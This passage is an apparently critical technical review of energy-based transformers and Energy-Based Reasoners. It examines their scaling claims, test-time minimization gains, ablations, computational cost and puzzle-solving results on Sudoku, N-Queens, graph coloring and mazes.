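The first is a replay buffer, which shapes the energy near its minimum, as in IREM. The second is Langevin noise. Without it, the searches mostly follow direct paths to the minimum, and the regions to either side get little training. The third is randomizing the step size and the number of steps. In the one-weight example of the first section, a second step size during training would have exposed the misplaced minimum, because no value of the weight could have made both steps land on 2. Gladstone and colleagues draw a separate step size for every element of a batch, because a shared one made training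 converge poorly.

The researchers tested the measures by removing them one at a time and recording how much predictions improved with extra computation at test time. They used Dyck languages, a benchmark of nested brackets unlike the training text, and scored predictions by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, where lower is better. With every measure in place, extra steps and lowest-energy selection together reduced perplexity by 18.7%. The reduction was only 0.19% without random step sizes and 9.65% with a fixed number of steps. Removing the noise or the replay buffer made little difference, with reductions of 17.0% and 17.8% respectively. All experiments used the same random seed, so differences of a percentage point or two may be due to chance.

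The noise also reduced the gain from running one longer search without selection, which lowered perplexity by 17.2% in the version trained without noise but by only 7.19% in the full version.

### The comparison with a standard transformer

The baseline was the Transformer++, a modern recipe for feedforward language models, in its Llama 2 implementation. Gladstone and colleagues trained both designs from scratch on web text and compared how quickly perplexity improved as they increased the amount of data, batch size, depth, width, number of parameters and total computation. The EBT improved faster in all six comparisons. In the conference version, presented as a talk at ICLR 2026, they report an advantage of up to 35%.

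The language curves for data and batch size come from models with about 6 million parameters and a context of 256 tokens. A larger test again gave a scaling rate up to 35% higher, using models with 49 million parameters, a context of 1,024 tokens and 500,000 training steps, or roughly 130 billion tokens. The largest EBTs had about 800 million parameters, and no training run exceeded 10²¹ arithmetic operations, or about 1,300 hours on one A100 processor. To save computation, the main language experiments used feedforward layers no wider than the embedding in both designs. These layers are usually several times wider, so the baseline did not quite match the recipe that large language models use.

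On video, the models predicted the next frame in short clips of people handling objects. The EBT started with a higher error than the baseline, but its scaling rate was 33% higher for width and 34% higher for parameter count. The models saw the same clips many times, so this experiment measures how well they fit a fixed dataset.

A scaling rate is the slope of a fitted curve, so a model with a steeper slope can still perform worse at the sizes tested. In a blog post about the paper, Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge that EBTs still performed worse than the baseline when compared by parameter count or computation, where their advantage in slope was also small. An EBT performs several times as many operations per token as the baseline, so a comparison at equal data gives it more computation, which may explain part of its apparent data efficiency. Gladstone and colleagues instead attribute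 the EBT's scaling to learning to verify predictions, but they include no baseline with the same computation per token that could separate the two explanations.

The blog post estimates that an EBT would need fewer than 20 trillion tokens where a standard transformer needs 30 trillion. That is roughly a 35% reduction, but a 35% steeper slope does not imply 35% less data. Suppose the standard model's loss falls by 0.20 with every tenfold increase in data and the EBT's falls by 0.27. If their losses are equal at 1 billion tokens, the EBT needs only about 0.9 trillion tokens to match the standard model at 10 trillion. If the EBT's loss is 0.28 higher at 1 billion tokens, the EBT only catches up at 10 trillion, where it has used as much data as the standard model. The reduction therefore depends on the starting losses as well as the slopes, and both examples assume that the slopes stay constant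 over four tenfold increases. Gladstone and colleagues extrapolate to models a thousand times larger with a thousand times more data, and they cite a survey showing that small changes in set-up can easily alter such trends.

A smaller result, which does not depend on extrapolation, comes from comparing an EBT with a baseline model. The EBT had slightly higher perplexity on the training distribution (33.4 against 31.4) but lower perplexity on three of four other datasets, including grade-school math problems (43.3 against 49.6). It was slightly worse on the fourth, a reading-comprehension set. This suggests that EBTs transfer better to unfamiliar text, but the evidence is from only one pair of small models.

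### Cost and instability

Training an EBT takes more compute than training a standard transformer. A standard transformer with P parameters uses about 6P operations per token, 2P for the forward pass and 4P for the backward pass. One EBT step uses 2P for the energy, 4P for its gradient and 4P for the Hessian-vector product, for a total of 10P. The second sequence, which holds the candidates, doubles this to 20P, or 3.33 times the standard amount. The pretraining experiments used two steps, so they took about 6.66 times as much compute per token. Gladstone and colleagues call these estimates approximate.

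The researchers expected more minimization steps during training to help, but could not train stably with more than two or three. Each added step lengthens the chain of gradients through which the error propagates. Training was just as sensitive to the step size, α. The values that worked were unusual compared with those in the earlier examples: between 5 and 500 for text, and 30,000 for video. With a small α, the network had to produce a steep energy landscape to move the candidate far enough, and the gradients kept growing until training became unstable.

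Steep energies can make the search unstable because the largest safe step size α depends on curvature, as in the square-root example. *EBT × spectral control*, a small public reimplementation with 1.26 million parameters, shows the same effect in a transformer. Its ordinary version reached a cross-entropy of about 5, compared with 8.32 for random guessing. A version with a sharper initial energy diverged to about 350. The sharper version reached about 5.7 when the program estimated the largest curvature during the search and reduced α to match.

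No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 35% figure. Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the closest later attempt in *OpenEBFM*, training energy-based language models with 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Their models search over a latent state rather than over the prediction itself. Each model starts from a random latent state, takes one step to lower an energy that depends on the context and that state, and passes the result to an ordinary output layer that predicts the next token.

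At equal numbers of training tokens, these models beat GPT-style baselines. In runs of up to about 10 billion tokens, they matched the baseline's final performance with 1.04 billion fewer tokens on one web dataset and 1.61 billion fewer on another. The largest model trained on the first dataset averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tests, compared with 39.8% for its baseline. These gains support the idea that a gradient step inside the network improves data efficiency. They are weaker evidence about search, since a single step of fixed size is a fixed sequence of computations. Pu and colleagues report curves at equal computation only for their own models, so it remains unclear here too whether the advantage over the baselines holds when computation is equal.

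Second derivatives are also the reason nobody has trained much larger energy-based transformers. Engineers train very large models by splitting each one across many processors, but the standard software for this does not yet handle second derivatives efficiently. Each model therefore had to fit in the memory of a single H200 processor.

### Blurred answers when many are valid

Gladstone and colleagues also tried generating images from captions, with poor results. Hundreds of photographs in their dataset might fit a caption like "giraffe with a long neck", and the EBT often produced a blurred image instead of any one of them. They attribute this to the shape of the energy landscape, which unrolled training pushes to be convex, like a bowl, around each training answer. When many answers share an input, the bowls merge into one whose lowest point is at the average of those answers. The researchers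 do not regard the problem as fundamental, and suggest that more detailed inputs might help.

The loss would have much the same effect even without an assumption about convexity, at least if these runs used squared error as the denoising runs did. Squared error is lowest, on average, when the model predicts the mean of the valid answers, as with the feedforward network in the square-root example. A random starting point carries no information about which answer the training example will contain, so the mean is the best end point from every start. An energy function can have two valleys, but this way of training does not encourage it to form them.

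The average of two photographs is usually not a photograph. Text prediction does not have this problem because the candidate is already a distribution. Averaging "always mouse" and "always bird" gives each word an even chance, which is a correct prediction.

Contrastive training can keep low-energy regions separate. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained a 609-million-parameter transformer energy model to generate images of a given class, such as "lemon". The wrong answers used in training came from 40-step noisy searches on the model's own energy. If such a search ends in a blurred average, training raises the energy there. The model scored 3.82 on the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). A diffusion transformer of similar size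 scored 9.62, which improved to 2.27 with guidance, a technique that trades variety for sharper images.

The result weakens the objection that contrastive training cannot handle high-dimensional answers, although the search ran on a compressed version of each image, with 4,096 numbers instead of nearly 200,000 pixel values. Lee and colleagues also supplemented the contrastive loss by training the network's internal features to match those of an existing vision model. In a smaller version with 122 million parameters, leaving this out worsened the score from 19.9 to 42.8.

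## Energy-based transformers: whether extra minimization steps help

An EBT can keep lowering the energy of its candidate for as long as the user allows. Gladstone and colleagues call the improvement from these extra steps "System 2 Thinking" and report gains of up to 29% on text unlike the training data. The gains are probably real for the models they tested, but those models were very small, and the experiments don't show whether an ordinary network would have made better use of the same computation.

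### What counts as a gain

The paper defines the gain as a percentage. P(x, θ, F) stands for the performance on input x of a model with weights θ that uses F function evaluations, and F₀ for the smallest number of evaluations that gives a valid prediction. The measure is then

STT(x, θ, F) = average over x of [ P(x, θ, F) / P(x, θ, F₀) − 1 ]

Each forward pass counts as one evaluation, so each minimization step adds one evaluation. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% counts as a 20% relative improvement. For language, the researchers count a drop in perplexity as an improvement, because lower perplexity means better predictions.

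The measure compares a model only with itself, and a model that starts badly has more room to improve. This matters because the System 2 models, which the researchers used for the language tests, have a higher pretraining loss than the System 1 models at the sizes tested. Gladstone and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between pretraining performance and gains at test time. The choice of F₀ also matters, because the System 2 models took two or three steps per search in training. If the count starts from a single step, part of the gain comes from the search reaching the length used in training.

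Counting forward passes also understates the cost. Each step needs a backward pass to obtain the gradient, which takes about as much arithmetic again.

The extra evaluations can be used to run more steps on one candidate, which the paper calls "thinking longer", or to generate several candidates and keep the one with the lowest energy, which it calls "self-verification". More steps help if the energy still slopes towards better predictions past the point where searches stopped during training. Choosing among five candidates takes five times as much computation as a single search.

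### Perplexity on unfamiliar text

For these tests, Gladstone and colleagues trained an EBT and a Transformer++ at the smallest size in their study, with six layers and about 6 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables. *Transformers Energized*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the size as 44 million parameters, which is about the total counting two vocabulary tables. Each model trained for a million steps on batches of 128 sequences, or roughly 33 billion tokens.

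The four test sets were grade-school math problems (GSM8K), reading-comprehension passages (SQuAD), elementary math questions and the nested brackets of Dyck languages. Averaged over the four, more steps and selection together improved the EBT's perplexity by as much as 29%. The Transformer++ did not improve because it cannot take a second pass at a token. The first version of the paper reports 29% more improvement than the Transformer++, and the conference abstract reports an improvement of up to 29%, which is equivalent because the baseline's gain is zero.

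No test in this group measured whether the model solved a problem. Gladstone and colleagues chose perplexity because models this small rarely get the answers right, and because perplexity changes more smoothly than accuracy. The absolute values show that the models were far from competent. The EBT's perplexity on Dyck languages was 125.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.8% for the correct token. Lowering that perplexity by 29% would raise the probability to about 1.1%. If a text used four kinds of bracket, a model that guessed evenly among the eight bracket symbols would have a perplexity of 8 on those symbols.

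The EBT had slightly worse perplexity than the baseline on the pretraining data but better perplexity on Dyck languages (125.3 against 131.5). Gladstone and colleagues do not state how many steps or candidates produced the 125.3, so it is also unclear how the EBT compared with the baseline before the extra computation. If that figure already includes the 18.7% reduction that extra computation brought on this dataset, the shortest search scored about 154, which is worse than the baseline. If it doesn't, a full search would reach about 102, well below the baseline.

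### More steps or more candidates

The ablation on Dyck languages, whose combined gains appeared in the previous section, also measured the effect of extra steps alone. Each row after the first leaves out one training technique, and a negative number means the extra steps made predictions worse.

| Training set-up | More steps | More steps and selection |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 7.19% | 18.7% |
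| No Langevin noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
| Fixed step size | −1.47% | 0.19% |

More steps alone had no effect on the model trained with a fixed number of steps, and slightly harmed the one trained with a fixed step size. The full set-up randomly uses either two or three steps during training and varies the step size by a factor of about two. This modest variation apparently let the model benefit from a longer search. Varying the number of steps is not always necessary, since IREM generalized to longer searches after training with exactly five steps.

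The replay buffer is meant to prepare the energy for longer searches, but the model trained without it gained twice as much from extra steps as the full model did. Each row comes from only one random seed, so it is hard to tell whether the buffer reduces the gain from extra steps.

Selecting among candidates by energy added 11.5 points in the full set-up and nothing in the version without noise. Training with noise probably gives the energy landscape more places where a search can end. A single search then does worse on average, but the candidates differ enough that selecting by energy can find a good one. Without noise, most searches may end at nearly the same distribution, so there is little to choose between.

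For a user with limited compute, the version without noise seems like the better choice. Its gain from one search was only 1.5 points below the full version's gain from several. Gladstone and colleagues also describe this as a trade-off between performance and computation.

The ablation's best figure, 18.7%, is well below the headline 29%, even though the ablation used Dyck languages, where the paper's other results would predict the largest gain. The two numbers probably come from different training runs. The appendix's list of results from the two long-trained models does not include the ablation.

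### Growth with training data and with distance from it

Gladstone and colleagues also measured how the benefit of choosing among five candidates changed during training. Selection improved perplexity by 4% to 8% early on and by 10% to 14% later. Extrapolating this growth, they project a much larger benefit at 15 trillion training tokens, the amount used for the language model Llama 3 and several hundred times more than their own model was trained on.

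According to the appendix, the growth appeared only on Dyck languages and not on the other benchmarks, perhaps because perplexity does not respond evenly to improvement. In a separate test on ordinary web text, the advantage of ten candidates over two grew with training, although ten sometimes did worse than two. The extrapolation therefore rests on one model and one unusual dataset, and a single curve over that range could easily flatten.

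Across five datasets, the gain from maximum computation also rose roughly linearly with the distance between the test data and the training data. Distance here means the perplexity on a dataset divided by the perplexity on the pretraining data. With the EBT's reported perplexities, the distances are 1 for the pretraining data, 1.3 for GSM8K, 1.6 for SQuAD, 2.2 for the elementary math questions and 3.7 for Dyck languages.

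Gladstone and colleagues conclude that extra computation matters most on unfamiliar data, and compare this to people deliberating over new problems. But perplexity, their measure of unfamiliarity, can also be high because a text is hard for any model to predict. By this measure, a list of random telephone numbers would count as very unfamiliar even if the training data contained many such lists.

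The choice of metric might also produce part of the slope. Because perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, if extra computation cut the average cross-entropy by 5% on every dataset, perplexity would drop by 16% on the pretraining data and 21% on Dyck languages. Plotting the same results in cross-entropy would show how much of the trend remains. In their blog post, the researchers call the trend amazing but say it "needs to be tested more".

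### Whether harder tokens get more steps

One of the main arguments for the design was that its search adapts to difficulty. The evidence for this is a set of plots of the energy at each step for individual tokens. Easy tokens reach lower energies, as mentioned earlier, and the energies of harder tokens, such as "brown" and "research", settle less readily. A sequence of random text has higher energies than one similar to the training data. In a video, the energy of the predicted frames is high while the scene is nearly empty, falls once a blue garment comes into view, and rises again after it is gone.

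In the chosen examples, these plots show that the energy tracks how predictable something is, but not that the model takes more steps when prediction is harder. The published inference algorithm takes the number of steps as an input and uses it for every candidate, so "the" gets as much computation as "problem". *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026), which combines EBTs with a psychological theory of how people decide from remembered cases, likewise describes two options for the user, fixing the number of steps in advance or adding a condition that ends the search early.

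High energy would be a poor reason to continue taking minimization steps. In the earlier example with "mouse" and "bird", the energy could not fall below 0.67 because the sentence can end either way. Continuing until the energy was low would waste steps on every such token. "Brown" may have a high energy for the same reason, since many words can follow "the quick" and more computation can't determine which one the writer chose. More computation would help with other hard tokens, such as the last digit of a long sum, but the plots don't distinguish these from tokens that are hard because many continuations are plausible.

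Stopping when the energy or its gradient stops changing avoids this problem. An experiment could apply this rule to each token, record the number of steps, and check whether the tokens that get more steps are the ones whose predictions improve most. It would also need to compare perplexity against a fixed schedule with the same total number of steps. Gladstone and colleagues report no such experiment for EBTs.

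### Image denoising against a diffusion transformer

The image experiment compared a bidirectional EBT with a diffusion transformer (DiT), which could also use more computation. The researchers trained both models, each with about 400 million parameters, to remove noise from photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. The training noise corresponded to 10% of a diffusion model's noise schedule, and the harder test used 20%.

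| Noise level | DiT, signal-to-noise ratio | EBT, signal-to-noise ratio | DiT, squared error | EBT, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in training | 26.58 | 27.25 | 143.0 | 122.6 |
| 20% | 19.56 | 23.29 | 718.7 | 305.2 |

The signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, follows from the squared error, so the two pairs of columns show the same result. The EBT's lead is small at the familiar noise level and large at the unfamiliar one, as in IREM's denoising test.

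At 20% noise, both models performed best when they denoised the image and then denoised their own output twice more. The DiT took 100 steps each time and the EBT took one, so the claim of 99% fewer forward passes compares 3 with 300. Counting the EBT's backward passes, the saving is closer to 98%. Gladstone and colleagues had tried several ways of running the DiT, including more steps and a different sampler, and used the best one.

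The result is good evidence that the EBT can denoise images with little compute, but weaker evidence about long searches. Three steps is a small number, and feeding an output back in as a new noisy image is closer to repeating the task than to continuing to minimize the same energy function.

The choice of loss also favored the EBT. It trained directly on the squared error of the finished image, which the test also measures, while a DiT learns to predict noise at many levels so that it can generate images. This may not explain the whole gap, because training on squared error usually produces blur, yet the DiT's images are blurrier in the published examples. The paper does not include an ordinary feedforward network trained on squared error and applied three times, which would show how much of the advantage comes from the energy.

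### Controls that would make the comparison fair

For language, the simplest missing control is a larger transformer. A search with five candidates and three steps each makes 15 forward and 15 backward passes per token, which takes about as much arithmetic as one pass through a standard transformer 30 times the size. For a 6-million-parameter EBT, the equivalent transformer would have roughly 185 million parameters, close to the 176-million-parameter configuration in the paper's scaling curves. Making a transformer 30 times larger usually lowers perplexity by considerably more than 29%, so the EBT would probably lose this comparison.

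The larger model would also take more computation to train, so a fair test has to hold training computation equal too. The available figures do not favor EBTs there either. According to *Transformers Energized*, EBTs needed about ten times as much training computation as transformers to reach the same perplexity, in runs of up to about 10²⁰ operations, and their perplexity improved 3% faster as computation grew. At that rate, each tenfold increase in computation closes about 3% of the original tenfold gap, so if both trends continued, EBTs would catch up after about 33 more tenfold increases, far beyond any conceivable training run. At these rates of improvement, the case for EBTs has to rest on saving data or on better generalization.

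Comparing an energy-based transformer (EBT) with a larger model would test whether search is a good use of computation. A looped model is the natural control for testing whether the energy itself contributes anything, because it also refines an internal state over several passes but has no energy function. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) shows how to compare looped and ordinary models fairly. Every model applies 20 layers to each token. The ordinary model has 20 distinct layers, while the looped models keep two layers at each end and repeat a shorter middle block two, four or eight times. The looped models have 61%, 41% and 31% of the ordinary model's parameters, respectively, but all the models train on about the same number of tokens at a fixed compute budget. The compute count includes the small layer that feeds the input back into each loop. An EBT version of this experiment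 would also have to count the backward passes and second derivatives.

Which model performs better can depend on the training budget. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compared a recurrent model with an ordinary transformer of twice the depth at equal training computation, which allowed the deeper model to see about twice as many distinct tokens. At the smallest budget, the recurrent model was behind, with 0.783 bits per byte of text against 0.769 (lower is better). At the largest, the two were almost level at 0.718 and 0.717. Over the same range, the recurrent model went from slightly behind a looped competitor to slightly ahead. Researchers comparing an EBT with a looped model would therefore need to repeat the comparison at several training budgets.

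Selecting the lowest-energy candidate should be compared with averaging the candidates' probabilities. Because the logarithm is concave, the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction is never higher than the candidates' mean cross-entropy, however good or bad the energy is. The energy contributes useful information to the final choice only if selecting by energy beats averaging. The ablation compares selection with a single search, so it doesn't test this.

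### The researchers' replies and later work

Ordinary language models can use more computation by writing out intermediate steps before answering, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Gladstone and colleagues found that their models were too small to benefit from it, and expect that larger EBTs and standard transformers would benefit equally. They also argue that chain-of-thought reasoning is not enough, because it works in discrete words, is added to the model from outside, and still gives each token a fixed amount of computation, so one badly computed step can spoil the chain.

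This is a reasonable argument for varying computation per token, but looped models can do that too. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge recent models with this ability but set them aside because they are not widely adopted and generally do not work across different kinds of data. Elsewhere they argue that looped models lack a built-in score for checking a prediction. That difference is real, but its practical value depends on how much selecting predictions by energy improves results, which the controls above would measure.

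The energy-based transformer paper does not claim that extra minimization steps reproduce human deliberation. It defends "thinking" as a loose umbrella term, much as "learning" covers methods that have little in common with how people learn. The definition with F and F₀ does not depend on the name and would apply equally to a calculator that computes more decimal places of π.

There seems to be no published replication of the test-time gains, as with the scaling result. The closest follow-up, *Energy-Based Reasoners*, is by a team that includes Gladstone and two others from the original group. It fills several of the gaps by measuring solved puzzles instead of perplexity, comparing with looped models, and ending a search when the energy gradient becomes small. But it runs the descent on a latent state instead of the prediction, so its results do not settle whether the original language models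 make good use of longer searches.

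## Energy-Based Reasoners: descent on an internal state

In IREM, IRED and energy-based transformers, minimizing the energy changes the candidate answer itself. An Energy-Based Reasoner (EBR) instead searches over a latent state, an internal vector from which the model decodes an answer. *Energy-Based Reasoners*, published in November 2026, presents the design as a change to one part of the looped model, an existing kind of puzzle solver. Given one attempt per puzzle, an EBR with 1.8 million parameters solves 99.4% of Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of very hard puzzles.

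### Looped models for puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) made small looped models popular for puzzles. It keeps two latent states and updates them with two networks:

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)

The first update runs twice for each run of the second, and this cycle runs twice before the model decodes an answer from z_H. Training repeats this procedure up to 16 times on the same puzzle, using the error after each repetition to adjust the weights and starting the next repetition from the latent states the last one reached. This technique, called deep supervision, keeps memory use low because backpropagation does not extend into earlier repetitions. An extra output, the halting head, learns when training can move on to another puzzle.

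*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses a single two-layer network for both updates and treats the two states as a current answer and a scratchpad. TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters, while HRM solved 55.0% with 27 million. The paper also cites an independent analysis of HRM on a set of visual puzzles, where deep supervision raised accuracy from 19% to 39% and the two-level recursion added only about three points. EBRs keep the deep supervision and drop the second state.

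A later model, EqR, added random starting states and a little noise at each update. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, ran it many times on each puzzle and kept the run whose state was changing least at the end. EqR solved 93.0% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with one run each and 99.8% with 128. However, a looped model can also settle on a wrong answer. When Huang and colleagues applied the same selection rule to TRM, it could do worse than a majority vote.

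### Replacing the update with a gradient

Where a looped model computes its next state directly, as z ← f(z, x), an EBR computes an energy and takes a minimization step:

z ← z − α∇E(z; x)

For Sudoku, z holds 256 numbers for each of the 81 cells. The model adds an encoding of the clues to z and passes the result through two transformer layers similar to TRM's. A small head then turns each cell's output into one number, and the energy is the sum of these 81 numbers. The energy can still reflect a conflict between two cells because attention in the transformer layers mixes information between them.

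A separate linear readout decodes each cell's vector into a digit. Because there are so few digits, the readout depends on only a few directions in the 256-dimensional space. The other directions can hold intermediate results, much like IREM's scratchpad.

Restricting the update to a gradient rules out some kinds of motion. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers and a learned update turns (a, b) into (−b, a). Four updates bring the state back to where it started, so it never settles. No energy has this update as its gradient step, because an energy can't decrease all the way around a closed loop. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) observed oscillations in their looped model, FPRM, and shortened its updates whenever progress stalled. Gradient steps can still overshoot, as in the square-root example.

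Defining the energy on a latent state makes failures harder to diagnose. The energy comparison described for IRED works only if the true solution has a single energy, but in an EBR many latent states decode to the same board and may have different energies.

Defining the energy as a plain sum over cells also caused a problem on mazes. The model learned negative contributions for cells on the path, so a long detour could have lower energy than a short route. Forcing every cell's contribution to be positive fixed this.

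### Training in segments

EBRs use a version of unrolled training that divides a long search into segments:

1. Start from a random latent state.
2. Run a segment of minimization steps, adding noise before each step and rescaling the state after it.
3. Decode the last seven states, measure their errors and backpropagate through the last seven steps to adjust the weights.
4. If the state has almost stopped changing, move on to another puzzle. Otherwise, start the next segment from the current state.

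Backpropagating through seven steps is a compromise between IREM, which backpropagates through one step, and energy-based transformers, which backpropagate through the whole search but keep it very short. The loss gives more weight to errors in later states.

The full update, with noise ξ of scale σ, is

z ← Π(z̃ − α∇E(z̃; x)), where z̃ = z + σξ

The projection Π rescales each cell's vector to a fixed length, so the vector stays on a sphere and the state cannot grow without limit. On Sudoku, the noise scale falls from 0.4 to 0.05 as the search proceeds.

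As with energy-based transformers, training randomizes the number of steps and the step size α. The first segment has 7 to 15 steps, later ones have 15 to 21, and α varies between 200 and 250. At test time, every segment has 21 steps with α = 250.

### Making correct answers stable and wrong ones unstable

A search that stands still at a wrong answer can't correct itself. The researchers therefore added a convergence loss, which rewards the model for settling when its answer is correct and for continuing to move when it is wrong. The loss first measures the relative change r in the latent state over the last steps of a segment:

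r = average of ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖ / ‖z_{t−1}‖

It then converts r into a score between 0 and 1,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − r)/κ))

and penalizes the difference between p and the correctness of the decoded answer, which is 1 or 0. On Sudoku, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.05. If the state changes by 10% per step, p is 0.95, and the penalty is 0.05 for a correct answer but 3.05 for a wrong one. If the state changes by 40% per step, the penalties are reversed.

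This loss discourages spurious minima, but only in regions that searches reach during training. Unlike IRED's contrastive loss, it doesn't compare the energies of correct and wrong answers. Training shapes the slopes of the energy, so it affects the energy difference between two answers only indirectly, through the slopes between them. Only an experiment can show whether a correct answer has the lowest energy.

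### More steps, more runs and early stopping

The experiments on Sudoku-Extreme support using the energy in this way. The training set has 1,000 puzzles, each with 1,000 variants that preserve the rules, and the test set has 422,786 puzzles. The table shows accuracy by number of segments. For TRM, a segment is one repetition under deep supervision.

| Model | 8 segments | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
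| TRM | 79.3% | 83.6% | 86.6% | – |
| EBR, one run | 92.0% | 96.8% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| EBR, best of five by energy | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Training searches on Sudoku have at most four segments, or 78 steps. A 64-segment search at test time takes 1,344 steps, so the energy remains useful in searches about 17 times longer than any in training.

Choosing the run with the lowest energy also works well here. It gives a correct answer more often than choosing the run that has settled most completely, and nearly as often as an oracle that knows the solution. A single run fails on about 0.6% of puzzles, and the lowest-energy run of five fails on about 0.1%. If failures were independent, five runs would almost never all fail on the same puzzle, so the remaining failures must be concentrated on particular puzzles.

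Most puzzles need fewer than 64 segments. After each segment, the program computes the gradient of the energy along the sphere, ignoring the part that the projection would cancel, and stops if this gradient's length is below a threshold.

| Threshold | Average segments | One run | Best of eight | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 64 | 99.41% | 99.92% | – |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 99.41% | 99.92% | 10.8× |
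| 1 | 3.5 | 99.41% | 99.88% | 17.4× |
| 2 | 3.5 | 98.81% | 99.89% | 17.6× |
| 5 | 2.1 | 74.22% | 95.66% | 29.7× |

With a threshold of 0.2, the search averages fewer than 6 segments and solves 99.4% of puzzles, while a search fixed at 8 segments solves only 92.0%. The rule evidently lets some unfinished searches run much longer, although Hoover and colleagues found that the typical amount of computation hardly changes with a puzzle's difficulty rating.

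Hoover and colleagues also retrained the model with its published code and got nearly the same accuracy, 99.85% with five runs. On single runs, the stopping rule ended 99.35% of searches before the limit, and 0.21% of those had a wrong answer. TRM's halting head stopped at a wrong answer 2.37% of the time. The EBR rule did not work on mazes, where the length of the gradient stayed near 2, ten times the threshold, even at correct solutions. Mazes therefore need a fixed number of segments.

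*Energy-Based Reasoners* reports up to 345 times less computation at test time than EqR at comparable accuracy. This figure compares eight EBR runs with early stopping to 128 full-length EqR runs. But EqR can stop early too. On a sample of test puzzles, Huang and colleagues used a halting head to cut its computation by a factor of 5.8, while accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.4%. With a similar reduction on the full test, the EBR's advantage would still be about 60-fold.

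### Exploring several trajectories

Ordinary supervision can penalize a correct answer when a puzzle has several. In the square-root example, a search that reaches −2 has found a root of 4, but the loss penalizes it if the training data list 2 as the answer. The same conflict blurred the images that energy-based transformers generated from captions.

EBR addresses this with state-based explorative modeling, which runs several searches on each training puzzle and chooses which search to supervise and towards which answer. In the forward direction, the program compares the end points of K searches with the listed answer and trains only on the closest. If two searches end near 2 and −2 and the listed answer is 2, the search near −2 is not penalized. The other searches continue into the next segment, where the program may choose them instead.

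In the reverse direction, the program compares a search with several known answers and trains it towards the nearest one. A search near −2 then counts as correct if the data include −2. To keep all the searches from converging on one answer, the program doesn't assign an answer again until it has used 75% of the answers for that puzzle.

The researchers tested both directions on two tasks with many solutions. In N-Queens, the model completes a chessboard that is missing most of its queens, and in graph coloring, it colors a small graph with three colors. Coverage is the share of distinct valid solutions that the model finds in 20 runs.

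| Training | 8 queens, valid answers | 8 queens, coverage | 8-node graphs, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 65.4% | 75.9% | 83.4% |
| Forward, two searches | 72.2% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 100% | 97.9% | 88.5% |

Most of the gain in valid answers on N-Queens came from the reverse direction, which requires more than one known solution per training puzzle, but not all of them. The share of valid answers was 90.7% with at most two solutions per puzzle and 98.6% with at most eight.

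Exploration also helped slightly on Sudoku, where each puzzle has only one solution. Two searches raised single-run accuracy from 98.96% to 99.36%, but three or four brought no further gain.

### Results on the other tasks

With one run, EBRs completed 99.5% of boards with ten queens and colored every test graph without a conflict. The best earlier competitor was GRAM, a looped model that samples different reasoning paths. It completed 89.7% of the ten-queen boards and left an average of 31.3 conflicts across the 192 graphs with ten nodes.

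The reported lead in coverage is less certain. On ten queens, *Energy-Based Reasoners* reports 92.0% coverage for its own model and 57.5% for GRAM, but the second number comes from GRAM's paper, which calculated coverage differently. When Hoover and colleagues retrained both models and scored them with the same program, GRAM found 92.9% of solutions and the EBR found 92.5%. The EBR still had higher single-run accuracy, at 99.3% against 88.9%.

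On Maze-Hard, where the model must find a shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze, EBRs scored 87.4% with one run and 88.3% with five. FPRM scored 87.0%, so the improvement is small. The benchmark accepts only one shortest path per maze, even when there are several. When any shortest path counted as correct, EBRs solved 94.1% of mazes with one run.

### What the ablations isolate

The strongest evidence that the energy itself matters in this set-up comes from an experiment that replaced the gradient step with a directly learned update but kept the single latent state, the attention layers, the noise, the rescaling and the convergence loss. Single-run accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 98.96% to 60.05%, and accuracy with five runs fell from 99.79% to 76.59%.

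The result does not show that learned updates generally perform this badly, because the researchers designed the set-up around an energy, and parts of it are known to hurt looped models. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments, TRM's accuracy dropped from 87.4% to 71.9% with a single latent state, and to 74.7% with attention instead of a simpler way of mixing information between cells. A model with both a single latent state and attention could plausibly end up near 60%.

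FPRM is a counterexample because it also has a single latent state and stops when that state settles, yet solves 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme with a learned update. Movahedi and colleagues attribute its performance to changes that keep signals from growing or fading over many loops. FPRM has about four times as many parameters as the EBR, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the result suggests that the energy's advantage over a well-designed learned update is closer to 5 percentage points than to 39.

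The ablation also leaves computation unequal, because a gradient step includes a backward pass and so takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a learned update with the same layers. A learned update with four layers instead of two would be a fairer control.

Removing the convergence loss hurt accuracy even more, cutting the single-run figure to 45.32%. But this loss both shapes the energy so that correct answers are stable and makes the change in the state a usable signal for when training should move on to another puzzle. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, since the model had no other halting mechanism. Jolicoeur-Martineau likewise found that TRM generalized much worse without early halting during training, probably because it spent too long on the same examples.

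Another version, which partly separates the two functions, replaced the convergence loss with a learned halting head like those in HRM and TRM and reached 92.42%. Having some halting mechanism therefore accounts for about 47 of the 54 lost points. The remaining 6.5 points are a better estimate of what the model gains from tying stability to correctness.

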